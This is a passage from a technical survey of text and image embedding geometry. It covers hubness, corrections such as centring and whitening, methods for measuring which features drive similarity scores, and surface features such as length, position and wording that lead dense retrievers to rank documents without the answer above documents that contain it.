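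Skewness is 0 if the counts are symmetric around their mean and positive if a few items have very high counts. *GICDM* (2026) uses two other measures: how much more often the top 1% of items appear as neighbours than the average item does, and the share of "antihubs", items that are no other item's neighbour.

*MINER* (2026) reports how often each image appeared in the results of an image search with SigLIP 2, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space. The search ran 8,231 queries over 3,248 images and returned ten results per query, so each image would appear about 25 times if results were spread evenly. The most frequent image appeared 212 times, 1.6% of the images never appeared, and the skewness of the counts was 2.35.

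The share of items that never appear in any results should be compared with the share expected by chance. *HypRAG* (2026) tested 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages and found that 97.45% of the passages never reached any top ten when each passage's embedding came from a single special token. But 6,980 queries have only 69,800 top-ten places, so at least 30% of the passages had to be left out, and random results would have left out about half. The hubness is still severe, but less so than the raw percentage suggests.

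A shared mean can create hubs. An item's average dot product with all queries equals its dot product with the mean query, so an item that points further in that direction gets a higher baseline score in every search. Subtracting the mean from the queries makes this average zero for every item. *HypRAG* attributes hubs to distance, since documents near the centre of the collection are fairly close to everything.

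Adjusting the similarity scores can also correct hubness. *MINER* uses CSLS, which lowers the scores of items that are very similar to their nearest neighbours. This cut the skewness to 1.80 and the share of missing images to 0.4%, though the most frequent image still appeared 182 times. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also reports lower skewness in image and video search after rebalancing the table of similarities between queries and items.

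Some popular documents are relevant to many queries, so not every one is an error. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared 27 embedding models on 11 document collections. On all but one collection, embedding models built on decoders, the type of network behind most chatbots, concentrated their results on fewer documents than encoder models did. The queries were the same for every model, so relevance alone can't explain this difference.

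### When the scale of a coordinate is arbitrary

Centring and rescoring work only if the remaining distances are meaningful. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that they are not in some linear recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item.

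Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. Every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, so the predictions do too. But two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Since the predictions are identical, the training data can't be used to determine which cosine is right.

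If the matrices A and B produce the user and item vectors, we can rescale them to AD and BD⁻¹, for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, without changing the product ABᵀ. Whether training settles on one D depends on the regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. One common penalty applies only to the product, so it doesn't favour any D. Steck and colleagues proved that if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine of any two different items zero. Another common penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately. This fixes the scale, but the resulting similarities aren't guaranteed to match human judgements.

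They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that different reasonable choices of scale gave very different patterns of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If the model has to produce vectors of length 1 under a suitable objective, D can no longer be chosen freely. For such vectors |x − y|² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), so cosine and distance give the same ranking. Most modern text embedders are trained with cosine similarity, so the objection probably applies to them. But even uniquely determined similarities can be wrong for a user's purpose. In the bills and tweets example, source dominates even though all the vectors have the same length.

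### Four corrections and what they do to bills and tweets

**Centring** subtracts the mean m from every vector. This removes a shared offset but leaves the variances unchanged. In the bills and tweets example, where items have the vector (3s, t), the mean is already zero, so centring has no effect.

**Standardising** centres the vectors and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The example becomes (s, t), so source and topic count equally. This works well against rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates, but the result depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (3s + t)/√2 and (3s − t)/√2. Both have variance 5, so standardising divides them by the same number and leaves every cosine unchanged. Similarly, a feature spread over many coordinates can still dominate after standardising.

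**Removing top components** avoids this dependence on the axes. Mu and Viswanath's version centres the vectors, finds their principal components and subtracts each vector's projection onto the first D of them. They suggest setting D to about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. In the example, removing one component deletes source and leaves only topic, which is ideal. But if the vectors had been (s, 3t), it would have deleted topic instead.

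**Whitening** rescales every principal component to variance 1. The steps, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) sets them out, are to compute the mean m and the covariance matrix C, factor C as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ contains their variances, and then transform each vector:

x′ = (x − m)UΛ^(−1/2)

The example again becomes (s, t), this time however we rotate it. The table gives the scores for a search with a bill about immigration:

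| Correction | Bill about health care | Tweet about immigration |
|---|---|---|
| None or centring | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Standardising or whitening | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one component | −1 | 1 |

Standardising and whitening only make the spurious feature and the wanted one count equally, and whitening does worse in higher dimensions. Suppose topic occupies one direction out of 768 and the other 767 contain independent noise. After whitening, topic raises or lowers the cosine similarity by 1/768, or about 0.001, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Some versions of whitening limit this noise by keeping only the strongest components.

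Whitening also needs far more items than dimensions. If a collection has n items and more than n dimensions, whitening it with its own statistics generally gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(n − 1). *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) records retracted pilot results from 48 sentences. Whitening fitted on the test sentences had seemed to improve a correlation from 0.44 to 0.58, but the improvement was an artefact of having so few sentences.

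The effect of centring also depends on the mix of items. If 90% of the collection is bills, the mean is (2.4, 0), so centring moves the first coordinate of bills to 0.6 and that of tweets to −5.4. For a bill about immigration, tweets on the same subject now score −0.35 and bills about health care −0.47, so the tweets correctly rank higher. But for a tweet about immigration, tweets about health care score 0.93 and bills about immigration −0.35, so the wrong subject ranks higher. Centring helps here only when the search starts from an item in the majority source.

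Users also have to decide which texts to compute the statistics from. Principal components computed from the bills and tweets would reveal the difference in source, while components computed from Wikipedia might not, because Wikipedia contains neither kind of text. A general corpus is safer for removing what all embeddings share, but it may miss the feature that dominates a particular collection.

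### How the corrections perform on real embeddings

Ren and colleagues compared the corrections on five embedding models and several hundred tasks per model, using statistics from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points:

| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | Top component removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
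| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Removing one direction helped most where the shared mean was large, but the gain never reached one point. Whitening hurt every model. Removing a random direction did almost nothing, so the small gains aren't simply due to having one fewer dimension.

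The gains are larger for models with concentrated variance. Parupudi removed the top ten components from the embeddings of nine such models, and the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels for sentence pairs rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In ten models with well-spread variance, the same step lowered the average by 0.014, presumably because their leading directions carry useful information. Replacing cosine similarity with a correlation between the ranks of the coordinates also raised the first group's score, by 0.053, because even a huge coordinate then counts only as the highest rank. Neither change brought the first group close to the well-spread models, which averaged 0.602 with plain cosine similarity.

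Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising embeddings of individual words gave the best agreement with human similarity ratings. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because the rogue dimensions there vary too much for subtracting a constant to help.

*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening gave mixed results across models even on the sentence-similarity tasks it was designed for, and advises against using it for classification. A linear classifier could in principle undo whitening by adjusting its weights, but regularisation and limited training data make it harder for it to ignore the noise that whitening amplifies.

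### Does anisotropy harm retrieval?

Many studies found that making embeddings more isotropic improved results on sentence similarity tasks, and some found the same for document search. More recent studies found no benefit on some tasks. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) summarises these conflicting findings and concludes that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task.

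Much of the favourable evidence comes from contrastive training, which makes embeddings more isotropic and also teaches the model which texts belong together. Either change could explain the better results. Corrections applied after training are a cleaner test, and they improve retrieval only modestly. When Ren and colleagues removed the mean direction, retrieval improved clearly in 22 of their 38 models and got clearly worse in four. About four-fifths of the total improvement came from five models in one family.

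Comparisons across models also leave it unclear whether spreading embeddings over more directions improves retrieval. Rottach and colleagues found that no single geometric measure explained retrieval quality, though a combination of many measures predicted about a third of its variation on new collections. The most useful measure was effective rank, roughly the number of directions the embeddings use, and a standard measure of isotropy worked equally well in its place. This suggests that spread matters, but larger models tend to have more dimensions and may retrieve better for other reasons.

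The disagreement is partly because "anisotropy" covers both a shared mean and concentrated variance. The average cosine of random pairs mainly reflects the mean, which often does little harm. E5-large has an average cosine of 0.70, yet none of the 18 alternatives Parupudi tried beat cosine similarity on it by a useful margin. The variance share of the largest coordinate better predicted when alternatives help. Even concentrated variance is harmful only if the strongest directions encode something irrelevant to the user. In a collection where topic has the largest variance share, a topic search benefits from anisotropy.

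### Dropping half the dimensions

If a few directions dominate an embedding, the remaining dimensions might be expendable. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) randomly deleted half the coordinates of six embedding models, repeated this ten times, and tested the models on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The models kept at least 95% of their classification performance. On retrieval, five of the six kept between 94.6% and 99.6%, but Contriever kept only 87.3%, so the paper's headline figure of over 90% doesn't hold for every model.

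Anisotropy doesn't seem to explain how much performance embeddings lose when half their coordinates are removed. Takeshita and colleagues trained two models contrastively and saved copies during training. The embeddings became less anisotropic and performed better, but removing half their coordinates reduced performance by about the same percentage throughout. Correlations between coordinates didn't explain the size of the loss either, and in five of the six models, deleting outlier coordinates had no more effect than deleting ordinary ones.

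The study found many coordinates whose removal slightly improved performance, including 430 of the 1,024 in E5-large on classification. It suggests that random deletion removes helpful and harmful coordinates together, so their effects largely cancel. But removing any one of those 430 raised the score by less than 0.001, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

A simpler explanation may be that a dot product is a sum over coordinates. If each feature is spread over many coordinates, a random half of them gives about half the total, so similarities keep roughly the same order. This applies to spurious features as much as to the target, so dropping coordinates at random saves storage but should leave the same feature dominant. The exception is a rogue dimension, which a random half has a 50% chance of excluding.

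Keeping the strongest directions can be worse for retrieval than keeping random coordinates. When Takeshita and colleagues halved the embeddings by keeping the top principal components, Contriever retained only 77.3% of its retrieval performance and E5-large 90.6%, compared with 95.9% for random deletion. The other four models did better with principal components. For at least some models, directions with little variance contain information needed for document search.

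Language models that generate text can be far more sensitive to losing part of a vector. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the last internal vector that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose its next token. The model kept about 85% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, fell from 76% to about 1%.

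## How to measure which feature drives similarity

Unlike source and topic in the bills and tweets example, features in real embeddings don't come with their own coordinates. An analyst can still measure a feature's influence by labelling a sample of items, editing inputs, or tracing a score back to the words behind it. These are the main methods:

| Measurement | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
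| Neighbour composition | Labelled items | How often an item's nearest neighbours share each feature |
| Variance share | Labelled items | The fraction of the variance that a feature accounts for |
| Pairwise regression | Labelled items | How much the score rises when two items share a feature |
| Controlled pairs | Inputs that differ in one feature | How much the score changes because of that feature |
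| Attribution | The model and two inputs | The tokens or dimensions that produced one score |

Neighbour composition is the first test to run on a new search or clustering system. It measures the ranking that users get, and a few hundred labelled items are enough for a first look.

### Neighbour composition

The analyst labels each item with the target feature and any likely spurious features, such as source, language or length. A program then finds each item's k nearest neighbours and counts how many share each of its labels.

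The counts are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 90% of a collection is in English, about 90% of an English document's neighbours will be English even if the embeddings ignore language. If v of the n items have the same value, a random neighbour of one of them also has that value with probability (v − 1)/(n − 1). In the collection of 1,000 bills and tweets, a random neighbour has the same source with probability 499/999, or about 50%.

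A small k can hide the fact that source dominates similarity. At k = 10, the nearest neighbours of a bill about immigration are all other bills about immigration, so source and topic both score 100%. At k = 499, source still scores 100%, but topic falls to 50%.

A sharper test is to keep only the candidates that match the item on exactly one of the two features, then check which kind is nearest. For the immigration bill, these candidates are the 250 bills about health care and the 250 tweets about immigration. The nearest is always a bill. The two groups should be the same size, because a larger group is more likely to contain the closest item by chance.

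The mix of labels among an item's neighbours can't show why they share a label. For example, bills are longer than tweets, so a model that responds only to length would also group items by source.

### Variance share

To measure variance share, the analyst predicts each embedding from the feature's value and checks how much of the variation the prediction captures. Let xᵢ be the embedding of item i after centring, and let fᵢ encode its feature value as a list with a 1 in the position for that value and 0 elsewhere. Linear regression finds the matrix W that best predicts xᵢ from fᵢ, and the variance share is

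R² = 1 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − Wfᵢ|² / Σᵢ |xᵢ|²

For a categorical feature, Wfᵢ is the average embedding of the items in i's category. In the example, source predicts (3s, 0) but leaves the topic part, (0, t), unexplained, so R² is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted W on one set of items and computed R² on another. Using separate sets matters most for features with many values. Suppose 1,000 documents come from 200 authors, five each, and authorship has no effect on the embeddings. Each author's average embedding still partly fits the five documents it was computed from by chance, so R² is about 0.2 on the data used for fitting. On new documents by the same authors, R² is about −0.2 because those averages are mostly noise. A negative R² means the feature predicts the embeddings worse than the overall mean does.

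If two features are correlated, measuring each one alone counts their shared variance twice. Suppose 90% of the bills are about immigration and 90% of the tweets are about health care, with the vectors still (3s, t). Source alone now gives an R² of 0.96 and topic alone gives 0.68, for a total of 1.64. Topic explains most of source's variance because it predicts source. Fitting both features together and then removing each in turn avoids the double counting. The joint fit has an R² of 1. Removing source lowers it by 0.32, and removing topic lowers it by 0.04. Either feature could explain the remaining 0.64, and this calculation can't divide it between them.

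In most of their experiments, Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem because the features were independent. In a test with nested brackets, where sequence length correlated with other features, they controlled for length.

A feature can dominate similarity even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose source accounts for 10% of the variance along one direction, and 700 other directions divide the rest evenly. If the vectors have length 1 and a mean of zero, two items from the same source score 0.2 higher on average than two from different sources. The other 700 directions together shift the score by a standard deviation of only about 0.034, so same-source pairs nearly always score higher than different-source pairs. Variance share also depends on which features the analyst has labelled. If the labelled features together explain 15% of the variance, an unlabelled feature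 could still dominate.

### Pairwise regression

Pairwise regression measures the effect on the similarity score itself. The analyst computes the similarity of many pairs of items and fits

sim(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ × [same topic] + β₂ × [same source] + error

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, ss′ is 1 for two items from the same source and −1 for two from different sources, so it equals 2 × [same source] − 1. The same holds for topic. Substituting both into 0.9ss′ + 0.1tt′ gives

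cos = −1 + 0.2 × [same topic] + 1.8 × [same source]

Sharing a source therefore raises the score nine times as much as sharing a topic.

These coefficients are twice the variance shares because both features have two values. For a feature with g equally common values and a variance share of p, the coefficient is

p × g/(g − 1)

if the vectors have length 1 and a mean of zero, and the features are independent. Two items with the same value get p from this feature on average, and two items with different values get −p/(g − 1). A share of 10% thus gives a coefficient of 0.2 for a feature with two values but only about 0.1 for one with fifty. A coarse feature such as source can outweigh a detailed one such as topic even when their variance shares are equal.

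Fitting both features together also corrects for correlation between them. In the version where 90% of bills are about immigration, pairs that share a topic score 1.35 higher on average than pairs that don't, because most of them also share a source. The joint regression still estimates the topic effect correctly at 0.2, because some pairs share only a topic or only a source.

The usual error estimates for this regression are far too small because they treat the pairs as independent. A sample of 1,000 items yields 499,500 pairs, but each item appears in 999 of them. A safer method is to resample the items with replacement, refit the regression each time (leaving out pairs made of two copies of the same item), and measure how much the coefficients vary.

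The regression estimates a feature's average effect over all pairs, while search results depend on the few highest scores. A feature with a small average effect could still determine the ranking of the documents closest to the query.

### Controlled pairs

The first three measurements find associations in existing data. A controlled pair, two inputs that differ in one feature only, comes closer to showing cause. Examples are the same report in German and French, or the same web page with and without a standard footer. The analyst scores both versions against the same query, subtracts one score from the other and repeats this for many queries. A paired t-test then divides the average difference by its standard error:

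t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs.

Pairing removes the variation between queries, which can be much larger than the effect. Suppose 100 pairs have an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.005 and t is 4, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, comparing the two groups without pairing gives a standard error of about 0.014 and a t of only 1.4.

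A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. A shift of 0.02 does little harm if relevant documents normally lead by 0.3, but it can reorder the results if they lead by 0.01. The analyst should also record how often the edit changes the top-ranked document.

Changing only one feature is hard. Translation also changes a text's length and how the model splits it into tokens, and a language model that rewrites a text in another style may drop a fact. A control edit helps separate these effects. For example, if a translation lowers the similarity score by 0.10 and a paraphrase in the original language lowers it by 0.08, most of the drop probably comes from the rewording. The same design works for activation probes, whose scores shouldn't change when a harmless request is written in a different style.

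### Attributing a score to tokens

Attribution explains an individual similarity score by measuring how much each dimension or token contributes to it. Splitting a cosine by dimension is easy, and Timkey and van Schijndel found rogue dimensions this way, but a single dimension of a modern embedding rarely has a clear meaning. Token contributions are easier to interpret.

Most attribution methods assign one importance value to each token of an input. Opitz and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for similarity, which multiplies the embeddings of two inputs. The word "visa" in one text raises the score only if the other text contains something that matches it, so the explanation needs a value for every pair of tokens, one from each text.

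If an embedding is the average of its token vectors, the dot product of two embeddings equals the average of the dot products of all their token pairs. This split can mislead because a token's last-layer vector also contains information from the surrounding words. Opitz and colleagues warn that a match between two last-layer vectors doesn't show that the original words matched.

BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), traces the score all the way back to the inputs. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with one output value and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this until it reaches the input. BiLRP runs LRP for every dimension m of both embeddings. If rₘ(i) is the part of dimension m that goes to token i of the first text, and r′ₘ(j) is the part that goes to token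 j of the second, then

contribution(i, j) = Σₘ rₘ(i) × r′ₘ(j)

When LRP passes on the full value at every layer, the contributions of all token pairs add up to the dot product. In practice, some of the value is lost because the constant terms in the network's layers don't belong to any token. The method needs two backward passes per embedding dimension, or 1,536 for an embedding with 768 dimensions.

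It's hard to check whether an explanation is right, because nobody knows the correct answer for a real model. The 2020 paper tested BiLRP on a hand-written similarity function that counts matches between two six-digit sequences, and BiLRP's explanations agreed with the true matches better than those of three simpler methods. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to transformers and ran a more realistic version of this test. They trained a BERT model to predict how many nouns two sentences share, so a correct explanation should highlight only matching nouns. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the correct answer was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a comparison of token vectors and 0.62 for a method based on raw derivatives. The token-vector method highlighted identical words of every kind, although the model had learned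 to ignore most of them.

Vasileiou and Eberle combined explanations for 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark. In the weakest model they tested, an untuned BERT, pairings of a noun with the end-of-sentence marker were among the largest positive contributions to the similarity score. The marker has no meaning, so part of the score had little to do with what the sentences meant. This model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on sentence similarity.

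Opitz and colleagues also describe integrated Jacobians, which compare each input with an uninformative reference and add up the model's sensitivity at many steps between the two. In one version, the token-pair values sum exactly to the similarity score, but this version requires fine-tuning the model, so it explains a slightly different model from the one in use. An approximate version works on any model.

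Another option is to train a model that breaks down its similarity scores by feature. S3BERT, which the same survey describes, assigns parts of the embedding to aspects of meaning such as negation or number. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different numbers lower it. Its developers had to choose the aspects in advance, so this approach can't reveal a feature they didn't think of.

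Token attribution works best for features that belong to particular words. Language, style and length are properties of a whole text, so their effect may be spread thinly over every token pair. Token attribution also explains one document's score at a time. To show a user why one document scored higher than another, the analyst has to compare the explanations of both scores.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

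A feature dominates an embedding when its effect is large compared with everything else in the embedding. Analysts often judge a feature's strength by how accurately a probe can predict it from embeddings. A probe can be accurate even when the feature doesn't dominate, because accuracy depends on how the feature's effect compares with the noise in its own direction.

Suppose an embedding has 1,000 directions with equal noise, and a two-valued feature shifts it along one direction by plus or minus three noise standard deviations. A probe along this direction identifies the feature's value correctly 99.9% of the time, yet the feature accounts for less than 1% of the variance. On average, the cosine is about 0.018 higher between items that share the feature's value than between items that don't. Noise makes the cosine vary with a standard deviation of about 0.031, so the feature has little influence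 on which items are neighbours.

A probe can also detect a feature that doesn't help with the model's task, as the experiment with verb tense showed. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which small image networks learned to classify pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The researchers gave each picture one of ten colours and trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation between colour and type of clothing. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour from the activations that enter the last two layers, which do the classifying. The probes could still predict the colour when it was random and so couldn't help with the task.

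Walker and colleagues explain how a readable feature can go unused. Two groups of inputs can be perfectly separable at one layer, yet a later layer can map both to the same output, for example by giving the direction that separates them a weight of zero.

They propose probing a different quantity, the centroid, which is the derivative of the sum of the network's outputs with respect to each activation. It describes how the later layers respond to an input. Probes could read colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task. This is promising, but the comparison is flawed when every type of clothing has its own colour, because a probe can then predict the colour from the type of clothing even if the network ignores colour. The result for random colours doesn't have this problem.

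### Finding features nobody suspected

The measurements above, apart from attribution, start from a feature that the analyst already has in mind. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe a way to find unexpected ones in image search with vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text. One model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "tie" or "brick wall". After merging terms with the same meaning, SPELUNKA computes a shift for each one:

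shift = share of the top k images with the term − share of all images with the term

This is neighbour composition, but it uses a text query instead of an item and automatic labels instead of human ones. SPELUNKA repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples and reports a term if the 95% interval for its shift excludes zero. For text, sparse autoencoder features can take the place of captions.

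Caption errors shrink the measured shift in how common a feature is, but on average they preserve its direction as long as the captioning model mentions the feature more often when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose the model mentions a tie in a fraction α of the images that contain one and in a fraction β of those that don't. If the true share of images with a tie is p, the observed share is β + (α − β)p. Subtracting two such shares removes the first β, so the observed shift is (α − β) times the true one. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 20 percentage points appears as 12.

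This argument assumes that error rates are the same in the top results as elsewhere. If captions mention smiles more reliably in clear portraits, and the search model ranks clear portraits higher, SPELUNKA could report a preference for smiling that doesn't exist. The paper's guarantee for finite samples is also loose. For the top 100 of 2,000 images, it ensures the correct direction with 95% probability only when the expected observed shift is above about 15 points.

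A test on a second collection is more convincing. Parent and colleagues searched a set of face photographs for "person" with five models. In AIMv2's results, "Asian woman" was 19 points more common than in the whole collection, and "smiling" 12 points more common. Across the five models, 15 sizeable shifts involved terms that also occurred in a second set of photographs, and 14 of them went in the same direction there. Their sizes were less stable, and one shift for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The 15 shifts aren't independent, because several come from the same model.

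The researchers also introduced a bias themselves by turning a random half of a set of television pictures black and white. They then searched the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches, and SPELUNKA correctly listed the bias against black-and-white pictures as the strongest. Because the researchers chose the pictures at random, nothing else about the televisions can explain the result.

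Finally, Parent and colleagues checked how well the discovered terms predict the search results. They gave a classifier each image's similarity to 16 of these terms and had it predict whether the image was in the top 5% for the query. The average AUROC over six searches was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a baseline that groups similar images (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With fewer terms, SPELUNKA's lead was less consistent, and in a search for jewellery it trailed some baselines when it used two or eight terms.

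This test shows that the terms are related to the query, not that they are spurious. For example, bracelets should affect the results of a search for jewellery. Parent and colleagues acknowledge that SPELUNKA doesn't determine whether an association is relevant or harmful, so a person still has to decide that for each term.

### Predicting what a retriever will miss

The opposite problem is a relevant item that rarely appears in the results. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *With Argus Eyes* for entries in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. They tested each entry using related entries as queries; for example, a query for Romanesque architecture should find a church in that style. They embedded the first Wikipedia paragraph for each query and entry, then ranked the tested entry against 799 random entries with no direct link to the query. An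 entry's Retrieval Probability Score is the share of its queries for which it ranked in the top 50.

The number of candidates matters because some hits happen by chance. A random entry would reach the top 50 half the time with 100 candidates, but only 6.25% of the time with 800. Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, averaged only about 11%, less than twice the 6.25% chance rate.

Taghavi and colleagues then trained a small model for each of eight retrievers to predict an entry's score from its embedding alone. The correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, so the predictions explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation. When the researchers divided the scores into low, medium and high, the predictions fell in the right band 66% to 80% of the time. This accuracy is harder to interpret because Contriever, which had the highest, had such low scores on average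 that always guessing "low" would also have been right often.

Taghavi and colleagues conclude that blind spots are regions of the embedding space, and that an operator can find them before building a search index. But an embedding also encodes what an entry is about, so the predictor may have learned that certain kinds of entry, such as small villages, are hard to find, even if their position in the space isn't the cause. The correlation between position and retrieval failure is a useful warning either way, but it doesn't show what causes the failure.

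The researchers used these predictions to improve retrieval. They added versions of documents that included short Wikipedia explanations of the names the predictor had flagged as hard to find. They tested this on three subjects from BRIGHT, a difficult search benchmark, using nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality scaled here from 0 to 100. With the retriever BGE-M3, the score rose from 10.4 to 13.9. Adding unrelated text gave 10.9, and explaining randomly chosen names gave 11.5. Explaining every name gave 12.6 in one of the paper's comparisons and 13.3 in another. Selecting names by predicted score beat all these alternatives, though its lead over explaining every name may be small.

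## Surface features that outrank relevance in document search

A dense retriever should rank documents by how well they answer the query, but its scores also depend on a document's length, where the answer appears, exact wording, repeated names and writing style. These features can outweigh the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used controlled pairs to measure the effect of each feature except writing style.

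### Documents that differ in one feature

The researchers built their documents from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". A template turns each fact into a query ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"), and the object is the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues kept only facts with a single evidence sentence, one that names both the subject and the answer. By combining it with other sentences, they controlled where the answer appeared, how much text surrounded it and how often the document named the subject. They built 250 pairs for each test:

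| Feature | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the evidence sentence | Opens with a sentence that names the subject but not the answer |
| Length | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence plus the rest of the article |
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end |
| Wording | Same form of the subject's name as the query | Another form of the name |
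| Repetition | Evidence plus two sentences that name the subject | Evidence plus two sentences that don't |

Six retrievers scored the pairs. Two were versions of Contriever, before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. The other four (Dragon+, Dragon RoBERTa, COCO-DR and RetroMAE) also learned from relevance labels.

With 250 pairs, a t-statistic beyond ±1.97 is significant at the usual 5% level. Dividing t by √250 (about 15.8) gives the average score difference as a multiple of the standard deviation of the differences.

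Length, position and wording had the largest effects, and repetition had a smaller one. Whether a document contained the answer often mattered less than these features. Contriever without MS MARCO training even gave higher average scores to documents that lacked the answer. Comparisons between the tests are rough, though, because the edits differ in size. Removing most of an article changes it far more than swapping one sentence does.

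### Why extra text lowers the score

A retriever compresses a whole document into one vector, often by averaging its token vectors. Suppose each sentence contributes one vector of length 1, and the sentences are unrelated, so their vectors are perpendicular. The sentence containing the evidence has a dot product of 0.8 with the query, and the other sentences have 0. The average vector of a document with n sentences has a dot product of 0.8/n with the query. Averaging also shortens the vector to length 1/√n, so the cosine similarity falls more slowly, to 0.8/√n.

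With nine sentences, the dot product is 0.09 and the cosine similarity is 0.27. A one-sentence document that names the right subject without giving the answer might score 0.5, which would rank it higher by either measure. The cosine similarity falls further if the other eight sentences resemble each other, because their combined vector is then longer relative to that of the evidence sentence. If all eight have the same vector, the cosine similarity is 0.8/√65, or about 0.10.

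Fayyaz and colleagues call this dilution a "pollution effect". Four of their six retrievers replace the plain average with the vector of a special token that gathers information from the whole text, and these also scored long documents lower. Splitting documents into short passages before embedding them should reduce the dilution, but a passage may then lack the name or date that connects it to the query.

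Length may also be the most common problem in practice. In a preliminary review of 60 failed searches, the researchers linked 33 to long documents, 11 to exact wording and only two to position. So a strong effect in a controlled test isn't necessarily a common cause of failure.

### Position, wording and repetition

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested position by moving the evidence sentence step by step through the document. All the retrievers scored the document lower when the sentence came later. The effect was strongest in Dragon RoBERTa and the MS MARCO version of Contriever, and weaker in Dragon+ and RetroMAE. Averaging alone can't explain this, since an average doesn't depend on order. Earlier work by Coelho and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that the bias appears during contrastive pre-training and grows with training on MS MARCO. Many texts introduce their subject at the start,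 so a model can probably reduce its training loss by giving the opening more weight.

The wording test used names with a short and a long form, such as "NYC" and "New York City". When the query used the short form, documents that also used it scored higher than documents that used the long form, with t-statistics from 13 to 17 across the six retrievers. The average difference was therefore about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. When the query used the long form, the t-statistics were between 19 and 22, but long names span several tokens, so repetition may have added to the effect.

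Spelling can also matter. In one failed search, the tokens of "esteban gomez" didn't match those of "estevao gomes", although both names refer to the same person. A model has to learn such equivalences from examples, and it may have seen none for rarely mentioned people.

Scores rose with the number of times a document named the subject and fell with the document's length, so a long article that names its subject many times can score higher or lower than a short one that names it once. In the averaging model, the score depends more on the proportion of sentences about the subject than on their number.

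### Several features against one answer

The last test combined several features that favored a document without the answer. For the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", this foil document repeated the game's name twice and then reported that the game received mixed reviews. The other document contained the sentence that names the publisher, between two copies of the same four sentences about a Nigerian town.

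The six retrievers ranked the document with the answer first in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever designed for queries that require reasoning, did so in 8.0%. ColBERT did so in only 7.6%, even though it keeps a separate vector for every token instead of pooling them, so pooling can't fully explain the errors.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary searches. Eight of the nine sentences in the document with the answer are about something else, so a system that ranks whole documents by subject has some reason to rank it low. But anyone who can add documents to a collection can write a foil.

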